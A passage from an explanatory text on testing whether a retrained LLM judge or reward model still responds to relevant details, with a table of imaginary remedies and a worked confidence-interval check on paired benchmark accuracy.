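The new judge should still respond to relevant details. To check this, the tester can add a sentence with a real error, such as "On the airless Moon, however, the steel ball would land first," to a good answer. If this lowered the original judge's score by 3.0 points on average, it should lower the new judge's score by at least 2.7. Adding a sentence that corrects a bad answer should raise the score about as much as it did with the original judge.

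The third requirement might be that accuracy on an ordinary benchmark falls by no more than 2 percentage points. The table shows how some imaginary remedies would do.

| Judge | Spread, plain | Spread, new details | Fall after a relevant error | General accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 80.0% | |
| Remedy works | 4.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 79.4% | Pass |
| Ignores every added sentence | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 | 79.6% | Fail |
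| Moves all scores toward the middle | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 79.0% | Fail |
| Recognizes only the old details | 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 79.8% | Fail |

The judge that moves all scores toward the middle has a dilution index of only 0.03, because its two spreads are almost equal. Comparing its spread with the original judge's reveals the problem. Retraining a reward model can change the unit of its rewards, so the tester should divide each model's spreads by the standard deviation of its rewards on the same set of ordinary answers before comparing them.

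The whole confidence interval for each result must also meet the limit. If the successful remedy's spread of 4.8 has a 95% interval from 4.6 to 5.0, it meets the requirement of 4.5. To check general accuracy, suppose the tester runs both judges on the same 2,000 pairs. The new judge gets 66 pairs wrong that the original got right, and 54 right that the original got wrong. Accuracy has fallen by 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 1.7 to a rise of 0.5, so the remedy passes. With only 500 pairs and the same rates of change, the interval would run from a fall of 2.7 to a rise of 1.5, and the tester would need more pairs before accepting the remedy.
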